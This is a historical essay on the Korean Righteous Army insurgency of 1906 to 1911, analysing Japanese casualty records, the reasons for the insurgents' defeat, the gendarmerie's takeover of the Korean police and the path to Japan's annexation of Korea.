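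The proportion of prisoners varied enormously from one operation to another:

| Operation | Killed | Captured | Killed per captive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hongju, May 1906 | 83 | 145 | 0.6 |
| Seoul, 1 August 1907 | 68 | 516 | 0.1 |
| 14th Regiment in South Jeolla, from February 1908 | about 750 | about 700 | 1.1 |
| All Korea, 1908 | 11,562 | 1,417 | 8.2 |
| Southern campaign, autumn 1909 | about 500 | about 2,000 | 0.3 |
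| Army history, 1906–1911 | 17,779 | 2,139 | 8.3 |

The Japanese took many prisoners when they surrounded people, as in Hongju and Seoul and again in the south in 1909. In the hills, insurgents who could still run usually got away, and this difference must explain part of the eight-to-one ratio. But a running fight also leaves behind people with leg and stomach wounds, and pursuers who wanted prisoners should have found many of them.

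The count of prisoners is also incomplete. If the 1,417 captives of 1908 belong to the same series as the army's total, only 722 remain for all the other years, but about 2,000 people were captured in the southern campaign alone. The army's history may have counted only people captured in clashes and left out those whom soldiers or police seized at home. The 1908 figure may leave out the same group.

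Insurgents who wanted to give up could also go home and turn themselves in under the pardon edict, which was safer than surrendering in a firefight. The Suncheon history counts these surrenders separately from captures. Including them makes the overall picture less extreme, with roughly 13,000 killed by August 1908 and nearly 9,000 surrendered by October. But it doesn't change the picture for insurgents who were lying wounded when soldiers arrived.

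In 1908 the Japanese reported killing one in six of the insurgents they engaged, compared with about one in twelve in the other years taken together. Officers may have inflated their reports more that year, or their troops may have killed more of the people they captured. Better weapons cannot explain the difference, since the Japanese had the same advantage in 1907 and 1909.

Some of the dead were probably not in a battle. The September 1909 police report from Jangheung, a district of South Jeolla, lists one clash with 40 insurgents, but 59 insurgents killed, two wounded and 160 captured. Even if all 40 had died, at least 19 of the dead were not in that clash. The police also recorded 101 guns taken, so many of these people may really have been insurgents whom soldiers caught in hiding. Or the police may have counted the people the army killed but not the army's clashes.

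Hong Sun-gwon (2013), in *The Suppression of Japanese Army and the Tactical Changes of Righteous Army*, describes a concentrated slaughter of insurgents by Japanese troops after August 1907. The shortage of wounded and prisoners would not prove this by itself, but together with the testimony of Hwang and of McKenzie's villagers, it makes it hard to believe that such killings were rare. How many of the 17,779 died this way is unknown and cannot be worked out from the surviving totals.

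### Guns and ammunition

The Righteous Armies failed to drive Japan out, and by 1911 they could no longer keep a guerrilla war going inside Korea. The two failures had somewhat different causes.

Poor weapons are the best-supported explanation for the insurgents' defeat. The Japanese had modern rifles and machine guns. Kim Yong-chan writes that the insurgents did not have enough matchlocks for everyone, let alone better weapons. O Yeong-seop also attributes the defeat of the Chuncheon rising, after a year of fighting, to superior Japanese weapons.

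Ammunition was at least as serious a problem as the guns. The six insurgents McKenzie met at Yanggeun had five kinds of gun among them, so they could hardly share cartridges. A band like this could fire for a few minutes and then had to leave. Retreat was often the only sensible choice once the cartridges were gone, though the Japanese army's history scornfully described the insurgents as losing the will to fight after one or two encounters.

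Japan worked hard to keep the insurgents short of arms. By the end of November 1907 the authorities had collected 10,067 matchlocks, about 2,760 Western rifles and some 129,000 rounds of ammunition, compared with the 90,000 rounds held by the entire Seoul garrison before the disbandment.

Confiscation reduced the supply of guns for anyone who wanted to join later, but it did not disarm the people already fighting. Most of the modern guns collected came from Hamgyeong, which was still quiet when the collection began. At Chungju, where the Japanese were already directing operations against insurgents, the collection of October and November brought in 48 matchlocks and no rifles. The historian Park Seong-su explains that the numbers were low in such places because the insurgents had the guns and were not going to hand them over.

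In May 1908 a *Yomiuri* editorial quoted by Shin confidently predicted that this gap in weapons would decide the war quickly. It stated that most of the rebels had only matchlocks or Korean swords, and that troops could deal with any band in one to eight hours. This was probably right about single fights, but Japanese forces fought more than 1,700 further clashes after the end of June. A defeated band could return the next week if enough of its members had escaped and somebody fed them.

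Bad weapons were therefore enough by themselves to rule out victory, but they did not end the uprising.

### No supplier abroad

A foreign supplier could have solved the ammunition problem, and the insurgents did get some weapons from abroad. *Hwanghaedo Pyeongsan Righteous Armies's organization and Activity*, a study of a band from Hwanghae province, found that its members travelled back and forth to the Russian Maritime Province and brought modern weapons into Korea. These weapons strengthened the band, which was still fighting when Japan annexed Korea.

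The insurgents did this smuggling themselves, though, without the support of any government. Russia had fought Japan over Korea only a few years before, but it was now trying to avoid trouble. From April 1908, under Japanese pressure, the Russian government told its officials in the Far East to move guerrilla leaders far from the Korean border. The officials were slow to act and banished the best-known leaders to Irkutsk only in 1911, so the insurgents had a refuge in Russia for three years, but nothing like a supply line.

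The strongest bands of 1909 were hard to supply because they were in South Jeolla, at the opposite end of the country from the Russian border. The Residency-General was also investigating arms smuggling and the sources of the insurgents' money. Even Hong Beom-do, who operated in the north-east, near that border, retreated to Manchuria in March 1910. Kim Yong-chan attributes the retreat to a fall in financial support, which left Hong's band unable to replace its supplies or repair its equipment.

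The insurgents' lack of foreign guns mattered much more than their lack of foreign recognition. Recognition would have changed the fighting only if some country had then let arms through its ports or across its border.

Regular shipments of rifles and cartridges to the insurgents would have raised Japan's losses, perhaps greatly, and could have kept the northern bands fighting for years. Whether this would have forced Japan to leave depends on how much Japan was willing to commit, and it had committed very little so far.

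### Separate bands

The collapse of the march on Seoul is the usual example of poor coordination, but individual bands were poorly coordinated too. Yi Gang-nyeon led the Hojwa Righteous Army, one of the main forces of 1907, but its combat units had their own commanders. Yi did not control promotions, rewards or punishments in these units, and they joined his battles as circumstances allowed.

A unified army would probably not have done better in battle. The insurgents had concentrated at Hongju in 1906 and lost the town in a single morning. Large bands were easier to find and needed more food. The Pyeongsan band joined others for some operations and separated from them afterwards. With the weapons they had, the insurgents probably could not have used much more unity than that.

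Coordination would have helped more with timing. Japan dealt with the last strongholds more or less in turn, first South Jeolla and then Hwanghae. If several regions had risen again during the southern campaign, Japan would have had to divide its force there or send for more troops. But the bands communicated by messenger and their leaders often did not know one another, so they had little chance of arranging this.

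Poor coordination made the uprising easier and cheaper to suppress. But it does not explain why the insurgents lost, since they had usually fared worse when they concentrated their forces than when they dispersed.

### Class and politics

Kim Yong-chan puts more weight on political division. Educated reformers in the towns wanted to recover Korea's independence through schools, newspapers and economic growth. They came to accept the insurgents' aim but still rejected armed resistance, and told the insurgents to go home and work. Righteous Army leaders mostly appealed to loyal subjects to restore the emperor's power, while many reformers wanted a nation of citizens with rights. Kim argues that the two movements could not unite because neither had settled what to do about the throne.

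Itō had made a similar observation in a speech that a Tokyo newspaper printed in February 1907. He said that Koreans had little political unity but a strong sense of being one people, and that this made them hard to manage.

This division probably left the insurgents with less money and fewer skilled people, and it may help explain why the war stayed in the countryside. There is little evidence that it decided the outcome. Recruits kept joining through 1908, and bands in Jeolla and Hamgyeong fought on without the reformers. The Pyeongsan band lost many of its Confucian scholars in August 1908, when they followed their teacher Yu In-seok to Russia. According to the study of that band, most of these scholars could not fight anyway, and the band became a more practical fighting force after they left.

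The reformers' main objection was that the uprising could not succeed. More of them might have joined if the insurgents had found a supplier and won some victories. Their refusal was at least partly a result of the insurgents' weakness, so it cannot fully explain that weakness. The Iljinhoe did more direct harm by helping the Japanese, but its unpopularity limited how much it could help.

### Informers, gendarmes and villages

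Once Japan had stationed gendarmes and Korean auxiliaries all over the country, the insurgents found it much harder to hide. The timing of the decline in clashes matches the growth of this network fairly closely. Clashes peaked at 467 between April and June 1908, just as the gendarmerie was starting to recruit auxiliaries, then fell to 369, 287 and 250 in the next three quarters. More posts should have meant more chance encounters with insurgents, so the fall probably reflects a real decline in the bands.

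The auxiliaries do not fully explain the decline in fighting. Two more infantry regiments had arrived in May 1908, and thousands of insurgents were surrendering. The season may also have mattered, because fighting peaked between April and June in both years. In the spring of 1909 clashes rose again, to 343, even though the gendarmerie now had more than 4,000 auxiliaries. Much of this fighting was in Jeolla, where local bands had better relations with the villages.

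Informers, whose role Cho stresses, were probably more important than the auxiliaries' rifles. The informers' contribution is difficult to measure because their successes usually appear in the records as clashes or arrests.

Village exhaustion is an even harder explanation to test. Insurgents needed food, money and silence from people who risked losing their houses if they helped. Two years of this must have worn many villages down, and the loss of financial support that drove Hong Beom-do out of Korea fits this account. In South Jeolla, though, very few insurgents surrendered before the autumn of 1909, and the bands could still find food and shelter there. The cordon of 1909 and the capture of their leaders defeated them.

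The loss of leaders was serious because most bands had formed around one person. Kim Sang-gi (2025) counts 120 clashes in the north-west of South Chungcheong province between 1907 and 1910. After October 1909 the Japanese arrested many leaders, and the remaining insurgents split into small groups. By early 1910 the resistance was dying out. Kim adds that the province had some mountains to hide in but not enough for a long war.

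Informers, auxiliaries and the searches of 1909 together best explain why the insurgents could not sustain a guerrilla war. Any one of these alone might not have been enough. The auxiliaries had failed to quiet Jeolla before troops cordoned it off in 1909, and without local information the troops would have had trouble telling whom to arrest.

### What Japan could afford

After the war with Russia, Japan had nineteen divisions, including the Imperial Guard. Shin estimates that its forces in Korea peaked at about two divisions during the uprising. Even if the insurgents had doubled their strength or found better guns, Japan could have sent a third or fourth division, though its government would not have welcomed the expense.

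Japan was also losing very few men. Tens of thousands of Japanese had died fighting Russia, largely over control of Korea and Manchuria, and 136 deaths in five years were unlikely to make the government give up what those men had won. Guerrillas with poor weapons sometimes win by inflicting more losses than an occupier will accept. The Righteous Armies came nowhere near doing this, and the Japanese soldiers they killed gave newspapers in Japan a reason to demand harsher measures.

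Japan did watch the cost, and through the auxiliaries it had Korea pay thousands of its own people to hunt the insurgents.

Japan was determined to stay and had troops in reserve, so the insurgents could not have won even if their bands had been united and every village had supported them. Only a foreign war or a powerful ally could plausibly have changed that, and the insurgents could not bring about either. Japan needed far less than its full strength to finish the war. In the first three months of 1910 its forces fought only 55 clashes in the whole country, and the regular army took part in six.

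## How was the uprising used to extend Japanese control?

The Japanese gendarmerie in Korea gained power through a series of ordinances and agreements that began in October 1907. Japanese officials cited the insurgents to justify most of these measures, and presented several as temporary. In 1906 the gendarmerie had 284 men and was closing posts. In June 1910, when the fighting was nearly over, its commander became head of all the country's police.

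### New duties for the gendarmes, 1907

Since 1906 Itō had been moving responsibility for keeping order from the gendarmes to the civil police. Imperial Ordinance 323, issued around the time Akashi took command in October 1907, reversed this. Its first article made "the maintenance of public peace and order" the main task of the gendarmes in Korea. They would serve under the Resident-General and take direction from the commander of the Garrison Army.

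Akashi read the article very broadly, telling Matsui Shigeru, the Japanese head of the Korean police bureau, that it made the gendarmerie responsible for order throughout Korea. He argued that the Korean police would "naturally" obey his commands because they were under Japan's protection. Matsui doubted that a Japanese ordinance was enough to bind them. He had good reason, since these police still formally belonged to another state's government.

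The Korean government soon filled part of this gap. In November 1907 Prime Minister Yi Wan-yong asked Itō for the Japanese gendarmes' help, "when necessary", in "executing the police authority of the Korean government". Itō approved the request and informed Akashi. This was at least the third time since July that Japan had obtained a Korean document inviting its forces to act. Yi may have wanted the help, since the insurgents had sworn to kill him, but he was in no position to refuse it. His wording left open who would decide when help was necessary.

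Some of Japan's gains in these months had little to do with the insurgents. In November the Korean government hired about 1,300 Japanese police advisers as its own officers, under the treaty that Itō and Yi had signed a week before the disbandment. In January 1908 Matsui took direct command of the provincial police, bypassing the Korean governors. Officials had discussed enlarging the police as early as May 1907, partly to protect tax money in places that, unlike the provincial governors' seats, had no police nearby. Japan would therefore have gained control of the Korean police even without the uprising, but probably through Matsui's civilians.

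### One command against "bandits", 1908

By early 1908 gendarmes and Korean patrolmen were often working at cross purposes, for example over how to treat insurgents who surrendered. In May the Residency-General and the Korean government agreed to put the Korean police under the commander of the Garrison Army. They said that suppressing "the bandits" required the police, the army and the gendarmerie to coordinate. (Historians have not found the original agreement, but a Japanese former police superintendent in Korea quoted it in 1917, and Akashi mentioned it in a letter at the time.) Members of the three forces began meeting daily at army headquarters to share information.

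In March 1905 the Japanese army's chief of staff asked for the police to work under local military commanders in all matters of public order, but the Japanese foreign minister refused. Three years later the army got a similar arrangement because of the insurgents. This is some of the best evidence that the uprising changed how Japan ruled and did not merely supply an excuse for arrangements already in place.

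The May agreement was meant for the circumstances at the time, and some of it lapsed. From October 1908, the three forces met only when necessary.

Japan also changed the men who governed the provinces. Since 1906 Itō had been trying to take taxation, the courts and the police away from Korean governors and county magistrates, who in the Residency-General's view used these powers for extortion. By June 1908, according to Uchida Ryōhei, a part-time employee of the Residency-General, the police held the real power and the magistrates were little more than copyists. According to *The Eve of Annexation*, the historian Matsuda Toshihiko's study of Matsui's police bureau, the governors protested at a meeting that June and won back the right to appoint magistrates. In July they also regained authority over the local police.

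Japan dismissed many long-serving governors in June and replaced them with Koreans it considered friendly. In July it installed a Japanese police chief in every province, so the new governors had formal authority over a department that a Japanese official ran. These changes gave the army and the gendarmerie more cooperative officials to work with during the campaign, when many Koreans were refusing to serve as magistrates because of the fighting.

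The uprising also slowed some of Itō's plans. In November 1907 he told the Korean cabinet that he could not merge counties or make other significant changes to local government until the countryside was calm. His civilian reforms had largely stalled, while the gendarmerie was growing quickly.

### The division of duties, July 1908

The arrival of thousands of auxiliary gendarmes worsened the rivalry with the Korean police. Itō wanted the gendarmes to handle armed resistance and the police to deal with the disorder afterwards. In July he had Oka Kishichirō, the Japanese vice-minister of the Korean interior ministry, work out an agreement with Akashi.

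Under Article 1, the gendarmes' main duties were to investigate, arrest and prevent "offenses against the state, recruitment of rebels, and assembly of robber bands". Article 2 left other work to the civil police. Two other articles called on both forces to respond flexibly in emergencies and in places where neither had a post. Article 6 gave the gendarmerie command over the police whenever its Article 1 duties required it.

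In one sense this limited the army, which had gained general direction of the police only two months before. But the first item in Article 1, offences against the state, covered much more than guerrilla war. A schoolteacher or newspaper editor could commit such an offence without having any contact with insurgents, and gendarmes would now have the main responsibility for investigating him.

Both police chiefs disliked the agreement. Matsui, whom Itō had left out of the negotiations, wrote to ask what would happen to public order if gendarmes commanded the police. Under Article 6 of Itō's text, the gendarmerie could give the police orders only when dealing with rebels, robber bands or political crimes. Akashi wanted to replace this condition with a right to command "whenever necessary to maintain unity with the police", which would have let the gendarmerie give orders whenever the two forces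 disagreed.

### How Japan justified the measures

Calling the insurgents "bandits" made fighting them a form of police work, which gave Japan a reason to assign police duties to the soldiers and gendarmes involved. Because a state always needs police, these duties were easier to justify after the war than they would have been if Japan had treated the insurgents as an enemy army. Some of the men in the hills were bandits, as Korean villagers had complained, but the July agreement put rebels and robbers in the same category.

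Japan's second justification was that it was acting for the Korean emperor and his government, as Hasegawa had claimed in his notice to the population. In January 1907, six months before the disbandment, Itō had told Japanese judicial officers in Korean service that they would "formally use the names of Koreans", while the people actually in charge would be Japanese. He said this also applied to the police. Yi's request for gendarmes later that year fits this method closely.

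Officials also presented order as a condition of reform. In a speech of April 1907, Itō said that Lord Cromer, who ran Egypt for Britain for more than twenty years, had told him that Britain had always sought to benefit Egypt and that Japan's work to assist Korea was extremely important. The title of the Residency-General's *Annual report for 1907 on reforms and progress in Korea* expressed the same idea. This 140-page English volume covered the year in which Japanese troops burned Jecheon. It was published in Seoul in December 1908, according to Yosha Bunko's *Korea, Chosen, and Tyosen reports*, a guide to such publications.

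Itō cared a great deal about foreign opinion. He had invited Ladd to Korea because American missionaries were sending home complaints about Japanese rule, and he hoped Ladd could help. When they discussed the visit at a garden party in December 1906, Ladd jokingly asked whether Korea was safe. Itō shook his fist playfully and said "But I will protect you", then pointed to his sword and said he was half-military now. In his book Ladd contrasts Itō's "friendly but firm hand of guidance and help" with the "mailed hand" of Itō's opponents.

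The contrast was fair for 1906, when Itō cut the gendarmerie's branch posts from 56 to 32, but by the time the book appeared in February 1908 he was enlarging the gendarmerie himself. That May an editorial in the *Chōsen shinpō*, a Japanese newspaper in Korea, speculated that he feared foreign criticism above all, but had realised that he could crush the insurgents without losing the sympathy of the Western powers. This was only a guess, but it fits what he did.

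### Akashi's plan for the villages

Itō seems to have seen the larger gendarmerie as a temporary departure from his policy, but Akashi did not. On 19 May 1908 Akashi wrote to Terauchi that Japan could soon subdue the insurgents "for the time being" if it used enough force, but that it would have to station small groups of gendarmes in every village to end resistance permanently.

In the same letter he wrote that a larger force would help Japan defeat the insurgents and make the people less rebellious. It would also help Japan collect taxes, promote Japanese settlement and enforce new laws. He called the expansion "a task of the utmost urgency".

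The first part of this argument was reasonable, since insurgent bands had often re-formed after a defeat. Taxes were also part of the war, because some bands collected their own. But Akashi's argument justified keeping gendarmes in any village, either to end unrest or to prevent it.

Akashi had especially ambitious ideas about settlement. Japan was preparing to set up the Oriental Development Company (Tōyō Takushoku), which would acquire land and bring over Japanese farmers. In another letter that spring, Akashi wrote that the company should "quietly penetrate the villages" with gendarmes in the lead. The gendarmes would advise on immigration, sit on the company's council and run its security. He was writing to a friend from the military academy and may have been showing off. Itō, by contrast, had argued in January for including influential Koreans in the company to avoid antagonising the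 population.

The civil police already did administrative work. They had escorted tax money and officials since 1906, and by 1909 they were also helping with forestry, public works, schools, and weights and measures. Akashi wanted to give this kind of work to men under military command and extend it to the smallest places.

### Matsui's objections

Matsui had studied police law at Tokyo Imperial University and visited police forces in Europe. On 21 February 1910 he sent the Resident-General, Sone Arasuke, a confidential paper of about 200 pages in which he argued against merging the police and the gendarmerie. Roughly a third of it covered Egypt.

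His main argument was that police work belonged to civil government because it dealt directly with the people, whereas an army put defending the state first. He thought armed force could suppress visible opposition but not "eliminate the roots of popular disaffection". Police officers who met villagers every day could explain Japan's intentions and correct misunderstandings. A survey of rural opinion by his bureau in December 1909 gave him some evidence. It found that many complaints concerned the Japanese army, while attitudes to Japanese civil officials showed some "signs of reconciliation". The bureau had an interest in that result, but it is plausible, since the army had burned villages and the civil police mostly had not.

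Matsui wanted the civil police to keep order in normal times, with gendarmes helping in emergencies. If both forces remained, he thought Japan should divide them by territory and type of work. Above all, he opposed letting gendarmerie officers command policemen, because he believed this would demoralise the police and make coordination worse.

Matsui drew his Egyptian evidence mainly from the memoirs of British officials. In 1883 a British officer, Valentine Baker, organised a gendarmerie of 6,000 men under army officers. Another British official, Clifford Lloyd, then took police powers away from the provincial governors, who strongly resisted. In 1894 Britain put the police back under the governors and placed a British adviser in the interior ministry. Matsui concluded that Britain had tried military control and found that it failed.

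*The Eve of Annexation* shows that he distorted this history to support his case. All the heads of the Egyptian police in those years were British officers, so the British rulers of Egypt can't have objected to soldiers as strongly as he claimed. His paper also mistakes Baker's successor, Herbert Kitchener, for an Egyptian, although Kitchener was one of the most famous generals in the world and had visited Korea only a few months before.

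Matsui's proposal would not have returned the police to Koreans either. In the same paper he praised the Residency-General for putting "all the actual power of policing into Japanese hands", down to the heads of local stations. In late 1909 Japanese nationals made up 43% of the civil servants in the Korean cabinet and the imperial household, compared with 8% for Europeans among Egypt's officials in 1896. Matsui also opposed the merger because he thought it too soon for Japan to take full authority over Korea's internal affairs.

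He therefore offered Koreans a milder form of Japanese control. It could still have mattered greatly to a farmer whether the nearest post belonged to a civil police force or to the army that had burned a neighboring village.

Matsui's paper reached Sone at a bad time. Sone also wanted to keep the two forces apart, and in December 1909 he had told newspapers that "iron-handed military rule" should be strictly temporary. But Tokyo recalled him in January 1910, during a dispute over the timing of annexation, and he fell ill. Matsui submitted the paper again when Terauchi succeeded Sone in May, but it had no effect.

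### The takeover of June 1910

Akashi had left the gendarmerie in July 1909 to serve only as chief of staff of the Garrison Army, reportedly in part because he saw no chance of merging the police forces. When he complained to Terauchi in January 1910, he wrote mostly about organisation. He said that gendarmes and civil police did the same work in the same places, which wasted money and bred "secret rivalries" among junior officers. Little fighting remained by then, so he had less reason to use the insurgency as an argument for a merger.

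In May, Terauchi's legal adviser, Akiyama Masanosuke, drafted a proposal to make the head of the gendarmerie head of the police as well, "at least until public order is restored". Akashi returned to the command in mid-June and reached Seoul on the 20th with the documents already prepared. Japan asked the Korean government to hand over its police, accept the gendarmerie commander as their chief, and keep paying for them for the time being.

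The Korean cabinet agreed unanimously within four days. Under the memorandum of 24 June, signed two months before Japan annexed the country, Korea entrusted police affairs to Japan "until Korea's police system is deemed complete". This limit was as vague as the one in the protectorate treaty, and it meant little because Korea had given up the only means of completing its police system.

On 29 June, Imperial Ordinance 296 set up the new organisation. The chief of police had to be the general who commanded the gendarmerie in Korea, and each provincial police chief had to be the gendarmerie commander in that province. Ordinance 302 allowed lower-ranking gendarmes to serve as police superintendents and inspectors, so they outranked the civil police who worked beside them. The auxiliaries formally joined the gendarmerie on the same day, with ranks equivalent to those of Japanese privates.

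All the civilian police chiefs in the thirteen provinces lost their posts. Six of their successors came from other branches of the army, four from gendarmerie units in Japan, and only three from the gendarmerie already in Korea. Most of the new chiefs therefore had no experience of fighting the insurgents in Korea, although such experience might have justified choosing gendarmes. Matsui had learned of the plan from Terauchi on 23 June. Two days later his bureau printed the Egyptian chapter of his paper in a pamphlet of his speeches, and he resigned at the end of the month.

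The gendarmerie's own history calls the takeover and merger of the police "prerequisites" for annexation. The historian Unno Fukuju suspects that Terauchi and Akashi also hurried because they feared the Japanese government would not let soldiers run the police once annexation was complete and conditions had returned to normal. If so, they were using the emergency while it lasted. But Terauchi was a leading member of that government, and Prime Minister Katsura Tarō had already decided to put local policing under one command. Without evidence of serious opposition in Tokyo, the gendarmerie's explanation is more convincing, that they wanted a single reliable force in place on the day of annexation.

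The insurgents were part of that calculation because the army was still moving troops to confront bands in the centre and north. Japan also sent 1,000 more gendarmes between June and August and posted 300 of them in Seoul, where officials worried about unrest over the change of government. When Japan proclaimed the annexation in Seoul on 29 August, gendarmes stood about every thirty metres along the streets and were likely to question even two people who stopped to talk.

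### Did the gendarmerie shrink when the fighting did?

Emergency powers act as a ratchet if they grow during a crisis and remain afterward. If Japan had enlarged the gendarmerie only to fight the insurgents, the force should have shrunk as the war died down. The figures below cover the gendarmerie and the Korean police, which included a growing number of Japanese officers.

| Year | Japanese gendarmes | Korean auxiliaries | Gendarmerie total | Civil police | Clashes |
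|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 284 | – | 284 | 3,404 | – |
| 1907 | 797 | – | 797 | 3,755 | 323 (August–December) |
| 1908 | 2,398 | 4,234 | 6,632 | 4,387 | 1,451 |
| 1909 | 2,431 | 4,392 | 6,823 | 5,315 | 898 |
| 1910 | 1,007* | 1,012* | 2,019* | 5,694 | 147 |
| 1911 | 3,296* | 4,453* | 7,749* | 6,007 | 33 (January–June) |

*Only gendarmes and auxiliaries on ordinary police duty.

The gendarmerie appears to collapse in 1910 because the figures count only some of the men. In *The Kempei Police System and Regional Control*, Matsuda compares these figures with army records, which put the whole force at between 7,600 and 7,800 at the end of that year. It had therefore grown by about 1,000 since 1908, while clashes had fallen by nine-tenths. There was one clash for every five gendarmes and auxiliaries in 1908, and one for about every fifty in 1910.

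*Summary of Principal Events. 1908*, a contemporary source in English, gives fairly accurate figures for the Japanese gendarmes and the civil police at the end of 1908: 2,000 gendarmes, 1,700 Japanese police and 3,057 Korean police. But it omits the gendarmerie's auxiliaries, so its readers would have thought the force less than a third of its real size.

The gendarmerie grew in two steps. The first and much larger came in 1907 and 1908, in response to the uprising. Growth almost stopped in 1909, when Sone had replaced Itō and fighting was declining. The second step came in the summer of 1910, when Japan was preparing for annexation. In July 1909 the Japanese cabinet had resolved to increase the gendarmes and police in Korea "as far as possible" as part of its annexation policy, so Japan was now maintaining the size of the force for annexation, though it had built that force to fight the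 uprising.

The gendarmes' posts had helped to end the fighting, and officials could reasonably fear that it would return if they closed them. That fear would explain keeping the force for a year or two, but not what happened afterwards, because the men in charge soon believed that the danger had passed. Terauchi reported to Yamagata after the annexation that Korea was largely peaceful and that in some places Japanese and Koreans even held parties together. Shortly before the annexation, Akashi had told his provincial chiefs that the revolts had generally run their course. He then instructed them to watch for socialists, anarchists and new secret societies.

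Japan moved its gendarmes into ordinary police work. Only about 27% of them were on such duty at the end of 1910, but nearly all were by the end of 1911. In October 1911 the gendarmerie opened 254 additional posts and the civil police 197. To staff them, the gendarmerie cut its smallest posts to five or six men each. A force expecting guerrilla attacks would have had good reason not to spread itself so thinly, but a police chief in the north pointed out that the change shortened the distance between a village and its nearest post.

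New regulations gave the gendarmes more reasons to visit. They could punish minor offences without a regular trial, and from 1912 the penalties for Koreans included flogging. They also had nearly thirty administrative tasks, including improving roads, explaining taxes and promoting the Japanese language. An official directive told newly arrived men that it was "grossly mistaken" to think their only duty was to subdue insurgents. Akashi had proposed a similar role for the gendarmes in May 1908, when the insurgents were most active.

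Itō's cuts to the gendarmerie in 1906 had shown that its growth was not inevitable. By 1910 the men who favoured military control ran the Residency-General, the gendarmerie and the war ministry, and no one with Itō's authority remained to oppose them. In 1918 Japan still had about 8,000 gendarmes and auxiliaries doing police work in Korea. It abolished gendarmerie policing the following year, after demonstrations for independence broke out across Korea.

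## Would Japan have annexed Korea without the uprising?

Japan would probably have annexed Korea even if nobody had taken up arms after the disbandment, because its leaders were already prepared to do so in July 1907. But the uprising may have affected when annexation came and how Japan ruled afterwards. There are three main views of what it did, and each makes different predictions:

- Resistance brought annexation on. If so, Japanese leaders who had been content with a protectorate should have changed their minds because of the fighting, probably when it was heaviest.
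- Resistance was only a pretext for something Japan already intended. In that case the plans should be older than the fighting, and their timing should have depended on something else.
- Resistance delayed annexation and made the resulting rule harsher. Leaders who wanted annexation should then have held back during the fighting and acted once it declined, and their plans for governing Korea should have become more severe in the meantime.

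All three could be partly true, since the same war could have persuaded one official to annex Korea and another to wait.

### Plans before August 1907

Some Japanese officers had wanted to govern Korea directly since the war with Russia began in February 1904. On 17 February, Ijichi Kōsuke, the military attaché at the Japanese legation in Seoul, proposed a government-general in which a general or lieutenant general would run Korea's diplomacy, military affairs, transport, internal affairs and almost everything else. The system Japan introduced in 1910 was very similar, with a Governor-General who had to be a general or an admiral.

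An attaché's proposal was not government policy, though, and Itō rejected this kind of military rule when he took office in 1906. The events of 1907 are better evidence of what the government intended. That April, while Japan was negotiating with Russia over their interests in north-east Asia, Itō urged Tokyo to make clear to the Russians that the "future development" of Japan's position in Korea could include annexation. Kubo Nobuko (2018), who quotes his telegrams in *Ito Hirobumi and Meiji Japan's Policy toward Korea*, shows that Itō expected annexation to become harder every year if things went on as they were. He worried about anti-Japanese feeling and the spread of Christianity. Korean hostility was therefore already influencing him months before the guerrilla war spread across the country.

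The cabinet thought it unwise to raise annexation until it was confident of Russia's agreement. On 12 July, however, ministers and elder statesmen met in Tokyo to decide how to respond to Gojong's mission to The Hague, and all agreed that Japan should annex Korea if he refused a new treaty. The Korean government accepted the treaty twelve days later, so they did not have to act on that decision.

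On 29 July Itō denied that Japan was annexing Korea, adding that it had no need to and that doing so would be very troublesome. Kubo points out that Itō could hardly have said anything else before the government was ready to act. But he may have meant it, since the new treaty gave Japan most of what it wanted and annexation would have risked an outcry in Korea and abroad.

Japan was already considering annexation before the disbanded soldiers and their allies rose up, as the vote of 12 July shows. But that vote was conditional on a refusal that never came, so it does not establish that Japan would have annexed Korea by 1910 without the uprising.

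### How Itō gave up on the protectorate

Itō wanted to show that Japan could reform Korea while leaving a Korean government in place, and the uprising made this much harder. He admitted that provincial reform had to wait until the countryside was calm, and in November 1907 he doubted that the budgeted taxes would come in.

At the height of the war, Itō was still arguing against annexation, citing the danger of more resistance as a reason. Lone cites a British consular report of June 1908 in which Itō said he had warned Tokyo of this danger. He thought that if anyone proposed annexation, the whole Iljinhoe would join their countrymen in "determined resistance". He was wrong about the Iljinhoe, which petitioned for union eighteen months later, but his warning is some of the clearest evidence that fear of resistance could hold Japan back.

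He was also losing interest in the job. In April 1908 a Nagasaki newspaper reported that he was "making ready to flee", because Koreans had no confidence in their cabinet and General Hasegawa's faction was hostile to him. In July he reportedly told Hasegawa that he had decided to resign and hand over to Sone. He then returned to Japan and was away from Korea for more than eight of his last twelve months in office. Clashes had peaked between April and June 1908, so the timing fits the view that the uprising wore him down. But he was also dealing with quarrels among the Korean ministers and a campaign by the Iljinhoe to replace him.

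Itō tried one last time to win Koreans over. In January and February 1909 he took Emperor Sunjong on two tours of the country, modelled on the journeys that Japan's Emperor Meiji had made to build loyalty to his new government. The crowds were unenthusiastic. At Daegu, a man approached the platform and said something while Itō was addressing the local gentry. Itō then told his listeners that if any of them wanted to resist Japan alone, they should "come and try".

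On 10 April 1909, Prime Minister Katsura Tarō and Foreign Minister Komura Jutarō visited Itō in Tokyo to propose annexation. They brought many documents because they expected him to object, but he said he had no objection. Later that month he said publicly that Japan and Korea were becoming one family. He resigned in June, and in July the cabinet resolved to annex Korea "at the proper time".

Kubo thinks Itō would probably have refused if the two ministers had come to him before the tours. This guess is plausible because the tours were Itō's last new idea for making the protectorate work. His change of mind is the best evidence that resistance brought on annexation. He was the most senior of the gradualists, the officials who wanted to extend control over Korea in stages and put off formal annexation, and he gave way after two years in which he could not carry out his reforms.

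However, many Koreans who never joined a band also rejected his reforms, and the people at Daegu were not guerrillas. Katsura and Komura had already decided on annexation when they visited him. The uprising probably weakened the main opponent of their plan, but it does not explain why they wanted annexation.

### Katsura looks for an excuse

A week after Itō agreed, Katsura wrote to the elder statesman Yamagata about how to bring annexation forward. He suggested having the Korean emperor and government "commit an indiscretion". Lone notes that Katsura's biographer cut this phrase when he published the letter, and that a later historian restored it.

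Katsura was clearly looking for a pretext, but he did not suggest the uprising, even though the fighting was growing again that spring. He seems to have had in mind something like the Hague mission of 1907, which Itō, on learning of it, had immediately called a good opportunity to take over Korea's taxes, army or courts. An offence by the Korean court gave Japan a grievance against the state it wanted to absorb. The insurgents were much less useful as a pretext, because Japan insisted that they were bandits and that it was fighting them on the Korean emperor's behalf.

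Japanese officials used the insurgents to justify enlarging the gendarmerie, but Katsura wanted a different excuse for annexation. This counts against the simplest version of the view that the uprising was Japan's pretext for annexing Korea.

### Sone against Yamagata and Terauchi

Itō's successor, Sone Arasuke, was a former finance minister who had served under both Itō and Yamagata. Katsura preferred War Minister Terauchi as Resident-General but did not want to lose him from the cabinet. He told Yamagata that with Sone in Seoul they could direct everything from Tokyo.

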